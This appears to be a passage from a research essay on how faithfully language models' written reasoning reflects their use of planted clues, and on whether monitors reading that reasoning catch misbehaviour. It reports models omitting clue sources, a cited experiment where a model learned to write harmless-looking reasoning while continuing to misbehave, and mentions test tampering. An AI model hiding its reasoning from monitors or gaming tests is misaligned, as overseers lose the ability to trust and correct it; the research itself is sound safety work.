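They chose mathematics problems that a model had got wrong in all ten attempts, with whole numbers as answers so that it couldn't guess, and wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One clue was an email containing a brainteaser and a remark that adding 4 to the brainteaser's solution gives the answer to the problem. They counted a clue as requiring written reasoning if the model gave the clued answer a probability of 1% or less when it had to reply at once. Among 21,272 runs with such clues, they found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed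 its steps nor mentioned the clue.

The standard was generous, because a chain passed if it showed every major step from the clue to the answer, even if it gave a false source for those steps. If the clue was "7 + 8 × 2", a model could write that it had dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2 and still pass, as long as it also added the 7. When METR required the chain to acknowledge the clue, models failed fairly often even on difficult clues. The result therefore supports trusting a chain to show the calculation when the reasoning is hard, but not to show where its premises came from. METR also used a special prompt to make the models rely on the clues, so the rates may differ when a model comes across a clue without that prompt.

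An unfaithful chain of thought can still help someone who only wants to know whether something is wrong. METR had another language model read the chains, without seeing the clues, and decide whether the model had used one. It flagged 99.3% of the runs with a clue and 3.8% of the runs without one. If only one run in 1,000 involved a clue, about one in 39 flagged runs would be flagged correctly, which may be acceptable if someone then checks those runs more closely.

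In Gema and colleagues' tests, how much the chain of thought helped depended on which monitor read it and where the evidence came from. It detectably helped GPT-5.6-Luna, the stronger of two monitors, when the preference was in the user's message, but not when the preference came through a tool.

Training can also destroy this benefit. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which developers rewarded a model for chains of thought that looked harmless to a monitor. The model learned to write such chains but kept misbehaving.

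### Evidence that would decide between these views

Researchers can tell incomplete reasons from false ones only if they know which internal processes produced the answer. They could build a model with two known ways of reaching an answer, switch one off, and check whether the written reasons still describe the disabled one. They could also show people a question with the model's written reasons and ask them to predict its answers to altered versions of the question. If the reasons don't improve the predictions, they haven't shown people what the answer depends on, even if every step is sound.

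If a model's written reasoning is informative when the model needs it to reach an answer, omissions should become rarer as tasks get harder for the model to do without writing. Evidence against this view would be a type of task for which the model reliably needs its text, but the text describes a different calculation from the one the model used. Researchers would have to repeat the test for each new model, because a more capable model may do silently what an earlier one had to write down.

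The easiest of these questions to test is whether partial faithfulness is useful. Researchers could repeat Gema and colleagues' experiment, in which the same monitor judged the same runs with and without the chain of thought, but use misconduct that nobody planted or instructed. They would have to label each run by what the model did, such as changing files or tampering with tests, and not by how honest its reasoning sounds.
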